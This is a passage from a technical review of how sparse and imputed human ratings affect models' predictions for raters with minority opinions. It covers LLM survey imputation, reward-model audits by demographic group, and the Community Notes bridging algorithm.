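**Training on the completed data.** Lowmanstone and colleagues next trained a multitask network on the original and the completed data. They measured its predictions with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two error rates for each label and gives common labels more weight. Filling in the missing ratings left the overall results unchanged at best. The largest loss was on Politeness, where F1 for the majority label fell from 0.38 to 0.22 with neural collaborative filtering and to 0.34 with multitask imputation.

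The overall score for individual ratings on the Gab Hate Corpus barely changed, but scores fell on the texts where raters disagreed more, which matters for minorities. F1 fell from about 0.72 to 0.65 on the 26% of texts with medium or high disagreement, while it rose from 0.965 to 0.968 on texts where raters mostly agreed. On Politeness, F1 fell at every level of disagreement.

**Imputed examples in prompts.** Imputation looked more useful when a language model had to imitate someone with few ratings. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to predict one held-back rating from each of the 30 raters with the fewest ratings in each dataset. The prompt contained up to 30 of the rater's real ratings, 30 imputed ones, or both.

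| Dataset | F1, real examples | F1, imputed examples | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (densely rated part) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Social Chemistry (sparsely rated part) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| SBIC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Stanford Politeness | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Imputed examples did best on every dataset except Politeness. However, each score is based on 30 predictions and is the best result from several versions of the prompt. For raters with many ratings, the researchers could replace the imputed examples with real ones, and neither kind did consistently better. The researchers conclude that the benefit probably came from having more examples rather than from imputation itself. The extra examples may also have helped by teaching the model the answer format, since a prediction counted as correct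 only if it contained the right label and nothing else.

### Multiple imputation and survey answers

Filling in each missing rating with a single best guess removes variation and treats the guess as if it were an observed rating. Multiple imputation, which survey statisticians have used for decades, addresses both problems by filling in each missing rating several times with different plausible values.

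A standard version is predictive mean matching. It uses regression to predict a person's missing answer from what else is known about them, finds people with similar predictions who did answer, and copies a real answer from one of them. If 30% of those people dissent, about 30% of the copied answers will too. The analyst repeats this to produce $m$ completed datasets, calculates the quantity of interest in each, and averages the results. The variance of the average is

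$$T=W+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where $W$ is the average of the usual variances within each dataset and $B$ is the variance between the datasets' estimates. Suppose that five datasets each give a standard error of 0.06, but their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined standard error is then 0.081. An analyst who filled the gaps once would report 0.06 and be overconfident.

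Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can fill in missing survey answers. They filled in more than 5 million answers in surveys from the United States and Germany. In each test, they took 500 respondents, removed half of the answers to one question, and filled them in again. They then estimated how strongly answers to that question were related to political ideology, which is a simple measure of who holds which opinion.

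For each missing answer, their best setup retrieved the 100 most similar respondents who had answered, put them in the prompt, and asked the model for the probability of each possible answer. A program then drew answers from those probabilities. The main measure was coverage, the share of tests in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient. A sound method should score about 95%. The table gives results for 140 Pew survey questions under three conditions: answers were missing completely at random, missingness depended on ideology, or missingness depended on the answer itself.

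| Method | Completely at random | Depends on ideology | Depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean matching | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| Most common answer among 10 similar people | 85.7% | 51.4% | 79.6% |
| No imputation (drop people with missing answers) | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |

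When the chance that an answer was missing depended on ideology, which the imputation methods had as an input, predictive mean matching had the right coverage, while coverage for the best language-model setup was 7 percentage points too low. The two methods had similar typical errors, but the language model's intervals were narrower. Copying the most common answer among similar people is much like filling gaps with the majority answer in the ten-rater example, and its intervals missed the true value in almost half of the tests.

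The language models also did worse on some topics than others. In their worst surveys, coverage fell to 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. Coverage was lowest on surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership. Coverage for predictive mean matching never fell below 86% on the same 14 surveys. The method also ran in seconds, while gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes on data-center chips.

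Holtdirk and colleagues found that predictive accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a good imputer in a test of 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ranked the prompts by accuracy and by macro-F1, which gives every possible answer equal weight. These rankings had a correlation of at most 0.32 with rankings by coverage or by error in the coefficient. Chance variation alone would have limited the correlation to between 0.58 and 0.69. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, the prediction measures did track the quality of the estimates.

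A decision-tree version of multiple imputation had the highest macro-F1 of any method both when gaps were random and when they depended on ideology, but its coverage was only 80% and 85%, respectively.

**Gaps that depend on the answer.** In the last column of the table, every method falls short of 95%, and none beats dropping the people with missing answers. The imputers learn from the people who answered, so they reproduce any bias in who answered. In the earlier example of a text that half of the offended raters skip, an imputer that fills the 15 gaps from the other 85 ratings adds about three "offensive" ratings. That puts the share of "offensive" ratings at 18%, when the true share is 30%.

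Prompting a language model without examples avoids copying this bias, because the model relies on what it learned from other sources. In these tests, this method came closest to the true distribution of answers, but its coverage was among the lowest. It was better at estimating how many people held each opinion than at predicting which people held it. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest keeping standard multiple imputation for the main analysis and using language models to explore how conclusions would change under different assumptions about the missing data.

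Missing answers are much easier to fill in for these surveys than for a typical rating matrix. The imputers could use 12 facts about every respondent, and only one question had gaps, with half of its answers remaining. In SBIC, 99% of the cells are empty, and matrix factorization uses no information about a rater except their other ratings.

### Predicting a distribution for each missing rating

*Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network designed for sparser data. For each missing rating, the network predicts the probability of every possible answer. During training, it learns to predict a hidden 15% of the known ratings from the rest. Each prediction can use other ratings of the same item, by the same rater or on the same question.

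One test of Marformer used 225 conversations between people and an AI system. Up to three of 24 human raters had judged each conversation on nine qualities, so about 12.5% of the human ratings were known. GPT-4o-mini had rated every conversation on all nine. For 25 test conversations, Marformer received only GPT-4o-mini's ratings and predicted 666 human ratings on a four-point scale. It could also use what it had learned about each rater from the other conversations.

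Singh and colleagues measured log-loss, which is lower when a method gives more probability to the rating a person really gave.

| Method | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the real rating |
|---|---|---|
| Marformer | 1.007 | 37% |
| Bayesian model that treats each rater as a mix of a few types | 1.093 | 34% |
| Each rater's usual ratings for each quality | 1.112 | 33% |
| Equal probabilities | 1.386 | 25% |

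Marformer did best, but only slightly better than a method that ignored the conversation and predicted ratings from each rater's habits. When trained on 10 conversations instead of 175, Marformer did worse than guessing, with a log-loss of 1.95.

A probability for each answer preserves uncertainty that a single guess would hide. But drawing each rating separately would weaken the connections between a rater's answers, as random filling did in the ten-rater example. Singh and colleagues point out that one can instead draw ratings one at a time, treating each as known when predicting the next. They didn't test whether the completed ratings preserve groups of dissenters, and they report accuracy only for all human ratings combined. The training method assumes that ratings are missing completely at random, which they did not verify for this dataset.

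### When people choose whether to give feedback

That assumption is especially doubtful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because users decide whether to click. Morandi and Viswanathan note in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) that unhappy users tend to respond more often than satisfied ones.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. If everyone is equally likely to respond, 25% of users are satisfied. But if 1.25% of satisfied users respond and 15% of unsatisfied users do, 80% are satisfied. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, so we can't use any statistical method to tell which is right without outside information.

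Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such feedback on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw average of the feedback differed from the true average quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A Bayesian model that grouped conversations by topic and had approximate information about response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Without that information, similar models were still 22 to 33 points off.

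They say operators can get the necessary information from any feedback channel. In the example, though, both explanations produce the same clicks, so an operator would also need something like a survey of randomly chosen users. The simulation estimated only average quality. To estimate what a minority wants, a developer would need to know how often its members respond when satisfied and when not, and those rates may differ from the majority's.

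### Reward models trained on filled-in judgments

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on an imputed rating matrix and then tested whether the imputation made it better or worse at predicting minority raters' judgments. Two studies come close by training reward models on judgments that no person explicitly gave.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use clicks and copying instead of ratings. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also in the habit of copying that kind of response. Copying therefore shows approval, but its absence could mean dislike or inaction. The method estimates the chance $y$ that a user likes a response and the chance $t$ that they would act on it. If they didn't copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is

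$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

With $y=0.6$ and $t=0.2$, this is 55%. ImplicitRM uses these values as soft labels to train the reward model, then updates its estimates and repeats.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. But the copy rate measures only the product $yt$. If $y=0.3$ and $t=0.4$, users copy 12% of the time, just as before, yet the chance that they liked a response they didn't copy is only 20%. To tell these cases apart, the method must rely on differences between responses and on the form of its models.

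The researchers simulated this kind of feedback on three datasets, making the chance of a response depend on the true preference. They then tested how well the reward model recovered the true labels. Each response had only one true label, so the test could not show whether the method favors a majority.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, generated extra judgments with a language model. For each pair in four preference datasets, they asked Llama-3-70B to choose a response ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If $k$ of the $n$ synthetic judgments favor the first response, the margin is

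$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

It is 1 if the judgments are unanimous, 0.6 if they split 8–2, and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model then minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-m\big)$$

where $y^+$ is still the response that the human rater chose. A larger margin pushes the scores further apart. When the gap is already 1, training widens it almost twice as strongly with a margin of 1 as with a margin of 0.

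The synthetic judgments affect only how strongly training favors the human rater's choice. If the rater chose $A$ and all ten synthetic judgments favored $B$, the margin would be 1, and training would favor $A$ as strongly as if all ten had favored $A$. This gives a dissenting rater more influence, but it also magnifies the effect of mistakes.

To test the method, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs with more than one correct answer, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On pairs with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on 25 pairs from PRISM, but the correlation fell slightly on two of the four datasets used for training.

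With 106 pairs, a correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06, though the difference between the two models is somewhat more reliable because both were tested on the same pairs. The target was three people's guesses about public opinion rather than votes from a population. People may underestimate how many others hold a view they rarely encounter, and a model that matched their guesses would repeat the error. Repeated answers from one language model have a similar problem, because they reflect the model's uncertainty, which may not match how people disagree.

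## Audits of whose judgments are predicted worst

An audit tests existing models to find whose judgments they predict worst. Because it doesn't change the training data, it can reveal a gap in accuracy between people but not what caused it. Some audits identify opinion minorities from the ratings alone, while others group people by traits such as age or religion.

### Raters who often disagree with others

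In October 2026, Lowmanstone and colleagues published an audit of 15 imputation algorithms, from simple averages to neural networks that process the text. The audit used 46 English datasets of ratings for hate speech, emotion, politeness and similar qualities. Each algorithm trained on about 95% of a dataset's ratings and predicted the rest. The algorithms learn from the same kind of sparse rating matrix as reward models, though none of them is a reward model. Most also have an advantage over a pooled reward model, because their input identifies who gave each rating.

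Each rater has a disagreement score (how often other raters gave different answers to the same texts) and a sparsity score, which is the share of the dataset's texts that the rater did not judge. Someone who judged 100 of 10,000 texts has a sparsity score of 0.99. The researchers then fitted this regression:

$$Y_{mda}=\alpha_{md}+\beta_D Z^D_{da}+\beta_S Z^S_{da}+\gamma Z^C_{da}+\varepsilon_{mda}$$

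Here $Y_{mda}$ is algorithm $m$'s average squared error for rater $a$ in dataset $d$, divided by the squared length of the rating scale. The constant $\alpha_{md}$ accounts for some algorithms doing better than others on a given dataset. $Z^D$ and $Z^S$ are the disagreement and sparsity scores, and $Z^C$ is the logarithm of the rater's number of test ratings. All three are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. $\varepsilon_{mda}$ is the part of $Y_{mda}$ that the other terms don't explain.

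The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.033. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean about 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100 judgments for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same coefficient would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25.

No single source of data or type of algorithm explains the result. Dissenters still had larger errors when the researchers redrew the 16 families of datasets at random 10,000 times and when they left out each of the six families of algorithms in turn. Leaving out the simple averages was an important check because a text's average rating is bound to fit dissenters worse.

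### Why fewer ratings seemed to make no difference

Prediction errors were not significantly larger for raters who had given fewer ratings (the coefficient for sparsity was 0.001, with an interval of −0.001 to 0.003), but this does not show that sparse data are harmless.

The regression compares raters only with others in the same dataset. If a dataset had so few ratings that an algorithm predicted everyone badly, $\alpha_{md}$ would reflect the poor predictions and $\beta_S$ could still be zero. The researchers also didn't test the effect of removing ratings, and raters who give many ratings may differ from the rest in other ways. If they rush, for example, their carelessness could cancel out the benefit of having more data about them.

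The control for test ratings may also hide part of the effect. The researchers included it because raters with few ratings rarely appear in the test set. But someone with many test ratings usually has many training ratings too, so $\gamma$ can include some of the benefit of extra training data.

The main limitation for the question of minorities is that $\beta_S$ is an average over all raters. An algorithm can use other people's ratings to predict a conventional rater who gave only a handful, but it needs a dissenter's own ratings to learn how they dissent. If sparsity made no difference for 90% of raters but raised the error by 0.02 per standard deviation for the other 10%, the average effect would be 0.002, which is inside the reported interval. Testing for this would require adding a term that lets the effect of sparsity depend on disagreement.

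*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) limited algorithms to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 known preferences per participant on three datasets. With more known preferences, balanced accuracy consistently improved and the predictions distorted the overall pattern of opinion less. Balanced accuracy gives each possible answer equal weight, so an algorithm cannot score well just by predicting the most common one. Earlier work that used only ordinary accuracy had not found this improvement. More data did not remove every limitation, and the study concludes that several come from the algorithms' design.

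### Unusual views or erratic answers

A high disagreement score can come from unusual views or from erratic answers. Suppose that 90% of raters answer "yes" to every item, one dissenter always answers "no", and another rater flips a coin. The dissenter's score is about 0.9 and the coin-flipper's is about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the majority. An algorithm could learn to predict the dissenter every time, but none can be expected to predict the coin-flipper correctly more than half the time. Errors on either rater raise $\beta_D$.

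Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret their result as a bias toward people with popular opinions, but acknowledge that they relied on the datasets' creators to collect valid ratings. Repeated judgments of the same text, as in the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would help to distinguish such a bias from invalid ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues discarded some of this evidence when they merged duplicate texts within a dataset and picked a rating at random if the ratings conflicted.

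Chance can also raise a rater's disagreement score. Someone with ordinary views who happens to receive contested texts will disagree with many of the other raters and will be hard to predict. This evens out over hundreds of texts, but some raters judged very few. Ten of the 46 datasets come from a single hate-speech corpus, which had about four ratings per rater and 1.6 per text after the researchers cut it down. In that corpus, a rater's score often depends on a few comparisons with one other person.

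The researchers suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines could raise accuracy by preventing mistakes, or by getting dissenters to answer like everyone else, which would remove the minority's views from the data. The audit compared raters under existing guidelines, so it can't show which would happen.

### Reward models and survey answers

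*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models directly against the opinions of demographic groups. Elle ran the tests in 2024, and the models are now old. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 60 groups defined by 12 traits.

For each question $q$, the reward model scored every possible answer $c$. Elle converted the scores into shares with the softmax function:

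$$D_M(c)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Each question's score is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the group's real answers, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Alignment with a group is the average of these scores. Elle used Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence for a similar test on PRISM.

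Overall fit depended mostly on the model, with alignment to all PRISM participants together ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank groups in the same order, from best fit to worst. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models fit people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among those they fit worst.

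The stable order could come from a shared bias or from the measure itself. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, softmax gives them nearly equal shares, which brings the model close to any group whose members disagree. A model that predicts 50/50 on a two-answer question has an alignment of 0.9 with a group that splits 60/40 and 0.6 with one that splits 90/10. Groups with extreme political views may simply be more united. Ranking the groups by their alignment with a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the order comes from this effect.

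The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose a group splits 70/30 between two answers. A reward model that scores the minority's answer 0.1 points higher has an alignment of 0.78, while one that scores the majority's answer 4 points higher has an alignment of 0.72. The first model ranks higher on alignment, but training against it would favor the answer that most of the group rejects.

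Elle then tested whether prompts could steer the reward models toward a group's views by adding demographic information in three ways: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer. If this worked, a single reward model could serve several groups. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models fit the groups better without the added text. In a separate test with stereotyped sentences, the prompts made two of five models more likely to reward the stereotype and one less likely. Elle found no evidence that prompting could reliably steer these models away from their biases.

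### Reward models and chatbot users

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Such ratings are closer to a reward model's training data than survey answers are. For every pair of responses to a prompt, they checked whether the model gave the higher score to the response that the user had rated higher. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs on which model and user agree, and the gap for an attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among its groups.

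The table shows the range of gaps across the nine models. The last column gives the number of models with a significant difference between groups (chi-squared test, $p<0.05$).

| Attribute | People in smallest group | Gap, percentage points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
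| Location | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |

The three largest gaps are for attributes with very small groups, where chance alone can produce large gaps. PRISM has three Sikh participants, who rated responses to 52 prompts. Even if each prompt supplied one independent comparison, the standard error of their agreement rate would be about 7 percentage points. Three people also can't represent Sikhs in general. The gaps for location are better evidence, because the smallest location group has 43 people.

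The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences between groups. A chi-squared test treats every comparison as independent, but the average participant rated responses to about 19 prompts, so a few people with unusual tastes can make a whole group look different.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models score some groups' perspectives higher than others. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, in at most 50 words, and then scored the answers with the reward models. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3 and Buddhist answers −7.2. No Buddhist wrote or approved the Buddhist answers, so their low score could reflect a poor imitation.

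When the researchers ran a check with real statements from institutions in seven countries, scores again differed by location, which they take as support for their finding. But the real Canadian statements scored near the bottom, while imitated answers from Northern America had scored near the top.

### A repair and its cost

To narrow the gaps, Li and colleagues propose Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It starts with pairs of imitated answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, from different groups to which the reward model gives very different scores. It then fine-tunes the model to minimize

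$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1)-r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$$

The first term pulls the two scores together. The second keeps the model's parameters, $\theta$, close to their original values, $\theta^{(0)}$, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. The next table shows the results for two reward models. The first row is the average gap in agreement over the nine attributes, and the other rows are scores on a standard test of reward models.

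| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but scores on the test fell by an average of 4.6 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger one. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, but 8.6 points is a large loss for a model meant to tell better answers from worse ones. They also tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the version that did best on the test data, which tends to inflate the result.

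A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that minorities are better off. A reward model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The researchers report that agreement improved for groups the models had fit poorly and fell somewhat for groups they had fit well. But FaRM trains for indifference, so if two groups prefer different answers to a question about abortion, the repaired model should give both answers the same score. It would no longer favor one group, but it would not have learned what either group wants.

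### Equal groups can hide unequal treatment

A reward model can fit every demographic group equally well and still mispredict the people in each group who disagree with the majority. Suppose that 80% of women and 80% of men prefer short answers, and the model always scores short answers higher. It matches 80% of the judgments in both groups, so a demographic audit shows no gap, even though the model is wrong every time about people who prefer long answers.

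If 90% of women and 70% of men preferred short answers, the same model would show a 20-point gap between women and men, but still a 100-point gap between people who prefer short answers and people who prefer long ones. Demographic gaps can therefore be much smaller than gaps between opinion groups. This matters for real data because Ali and colleagues found that people disagreed a great deal within every gender, political and ethnic group they studied.

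Opinion audits have the opposite weakness. They can show that predictions are worse for dissenters without showing that most of those dissenters share a religion or a country. PRISM is also poorly suited to an opinion audit because its participants rated responses to prompts they wrote themselves.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It tests each country's reward model on all of that country's PRISM test pairs, then on only the pairs where the rater's choice contradicts a global reward model. The second test shows whether a country's model has learned what is distinctive about its raters or only what they share with everyone else. The selected pairs also include choices made by mistake or in a passing mood, since these can contradict the global model too, and the paper cautions against treating the pairs as authentic cultural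 values.

### What could cause the gaps

Li and colleagues suggest that gaps by location, ethnicity and religion may arise because the people who label preference data are unevenly spread around the world. They had no records of who labeled the training data, so they couldn't test this. Some of the audited models also learned partly from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people.

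One comparison suggests that training data matter. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B start from the same language model but were trained on different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had gaps of 8.1 points by location and 14.9 by religion, while Eurus-RM-7B had gaps of 5.1 and 9.9. However, the two datasets differ in their subjects and in how the labels were produced, as well as in whose preferences they contain.

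The gaps could also come from the test data. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a reward model's agreement rate may be lower for a group whose members asked about more divisive subjects. People with basic English may also have given noisier ratings of English responses. Either would lower the agreement rate even if the groups had the same preferences.

An audit's format can also affect its results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined language models that rank applicants, which is a different task from scoring responses. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rank was 0.049, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Elle found that wording and answer order didn't affect the reward models' rankings, but checked this on only one survey question.

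Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on identical responses to prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person, so the demographic detail must have caused the difference. But the experiment did not test how well the model predicts the judgments of the people described. To find out whether pooling or sparse ratings cause the gaps in agreement, researchers would have to retrain the same model on different mixes or amounts of ratings, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with simulated raters.

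## Evidence from Community Notes and online deliberation

Developers rarely publish the individual ratings behind their reward models, but the social media company X publishes the individual ratings from Community Notes, its fact-checking system. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note appears under the post only if enough contributors "from different points of view", in X's words, rate it as helpful.

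Community Notes has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) excluded notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the remaining note-rater pairs had a rating, but the median note still had 37 ratings, many more than items in preference datasets usually have.

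The Community Notes scoring algorithm learns from a very sparse rating matrix and gives each note a single score that determines what everyone sees. It therefore provides evidence on how much of people's disagreement such a model preserves, and on how raters respond to the model. However, it is not a reward model. It doesn't read the notes, so it can't score one that nobody has rated, and X uses the scores to choose among existing notes instead of training an AI system. Raters also choose which notes to rate, so the missing ratings are probably missing not at random.

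### How bridging scores a note

The core of the system is a matrix factorization with one number in each rater's and each note's list. It predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

As in other matrix factorizations, $\mu$ is an overall constant and $i_u$ allows for lenient raters. The note term $i_n$ is high for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint, and the viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place raters and notes on a line. Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It infers the factors from the ratings by minimizing

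$$\sum_{(u,n)\ \text{rated}}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so if shared viewpoints could explain a note's support, the algorithm tends to attribute that support to the factors instead of $i_n$. A note appears only if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40, its $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

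Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and $\mu+i_u=0.2$ for all of them. The table shows the scores, ignoring the penalties, of three notes that all 100 people rated.

| Note | Average rating, larger side | Average rating, smaller side | Overall average | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by the larger side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Liked by both sides | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |
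| Liked by the smaller side | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The first note has the highest overall average, but only the second reaches 0.40. In this example, $i_n$ is 0.2 below the midpoint between the two sides' averages, regardless of how many people are on each side. This approach, which researchers call bridging, lets 20 people block a note that 80 people like. That protects a minority more than a pooled reward model does, although the 80 can also block the note that the 20 like.

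The fitted model does record the smaller side's opinion of the third note. The four terms add up to a predicted rating of 0.9 for that side's members. X's rule for showing notes doesn't use that prediction, so the minority's opinion doesn't affect which notes people see.

The score also depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint line, which the ratings alone don't determine. If we add $c$ to every $f_u$ and subtract $c f_n$ from every $i_n$, all the predictions stay the same. Moving the larger side from 1 to 0.6 and the smaller side from −1 to −1.4 would raise the first note's $i_n$ from 0.30 to 0.46, which is enough for the note to be shown. In practice, the penalties determine where zero lies. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough data the model recovers the true $i_n$ from honest ratings, assuming that the average viewpoint is known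 and that ratings are missing completely at random.

### What a single viewpoint factor misses

X uses one factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by fitting the model with zero to three factors and predicting the 2% of ratings they had held back. On 55.7 million ratings, the root mean square error fell from 0.377 with no factors to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but a third factor reduced it only to 0.289.

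The test was repeated after shuffling the ratings, which destroyed any real pattern of disagreement. The second factor no longer improved predictions, but it still accounted for half of the variance in the notes' factors. Researchers who chose the number of factors by variance alone would therefore have mistaken noise for a second dimension of opinion.

The second factor might have reflected a note's subject instead of raters' views. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID or Ukraine. They used half of the ratings on each of those topics to estimate the notes' positions, and predicted the other half. Adding the second factor to the first reduced the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine, so how people had rated notes on other subjects helped predict how they rated notes on these two.

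Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first factor as the left-right political divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions because COVID and Ukraine notes have the most extreme scores on it. The second label is tentative because they had no direct measure of trust, and the second factor in the COVID and Ukraine test only weakly matched the one in their main model. The factor may also partly reflect region or language.

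They then refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings to see what happens to notes that divide people only on the second factor. They looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on the second factor, compared with 11.7% of the most divisive fifth.

X's current rule would have rejected those notes under either model, because their $i_n$ was low in both. But the two-factor model shows that people at one end of the second factor found the notes helpful, while the one-factor model makes the notes look weakly divisive and less helpful to everyone. This is a milder form of the erasure that low-rank completion can cause, because the group's support survives, though only as a slightly higher average.

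Andreou and Sirivianos do not say what X should do about it. X would publish fewer notes than under its present rule if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one.

### Notes held back for lack of ratings

Notes from small groups can also go unpublished because too few people rate them. X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall median. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate, at 9.3%.

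Laprevotte shows how the penalty on $i_n$ produces this effect. Let $k$ be a note's number of ratings and $\bar r$ the average of what remains of them after subtracting $\mu$, $i_u$ and $f_u f_n$. Then

$$i_n=\bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

The effect is the same as starting every note with nine extra ratings of zero. To reach 0.40, a note with 100 ratings needs an $\bar r$ of 0.44, and one with 10 ratings needs 0.76. The note that both sides liked in the example above has an $\bar r$ of 0.5, so it would need 36 ratings.

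The penalty stops a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a note published. But Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 test, and 34% of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those old enough to check, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with past decisions. The rule counts support, opposition, raters and strongly partisan raters separately for each side. It publishes a note if, on all eight counts, its evidence is at least as good as that of five notes X has already published. The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have evidence at least as good as the new note's. All conditions must still hold after adding one hypothetical rating of maximum opposition.

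In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not. X asks some users to rate randomly chosen notes, and 86% of their ratings of these additional notes were "helpful", compared with about the same share for notes that only X had published and 91% for all notes that X had published.

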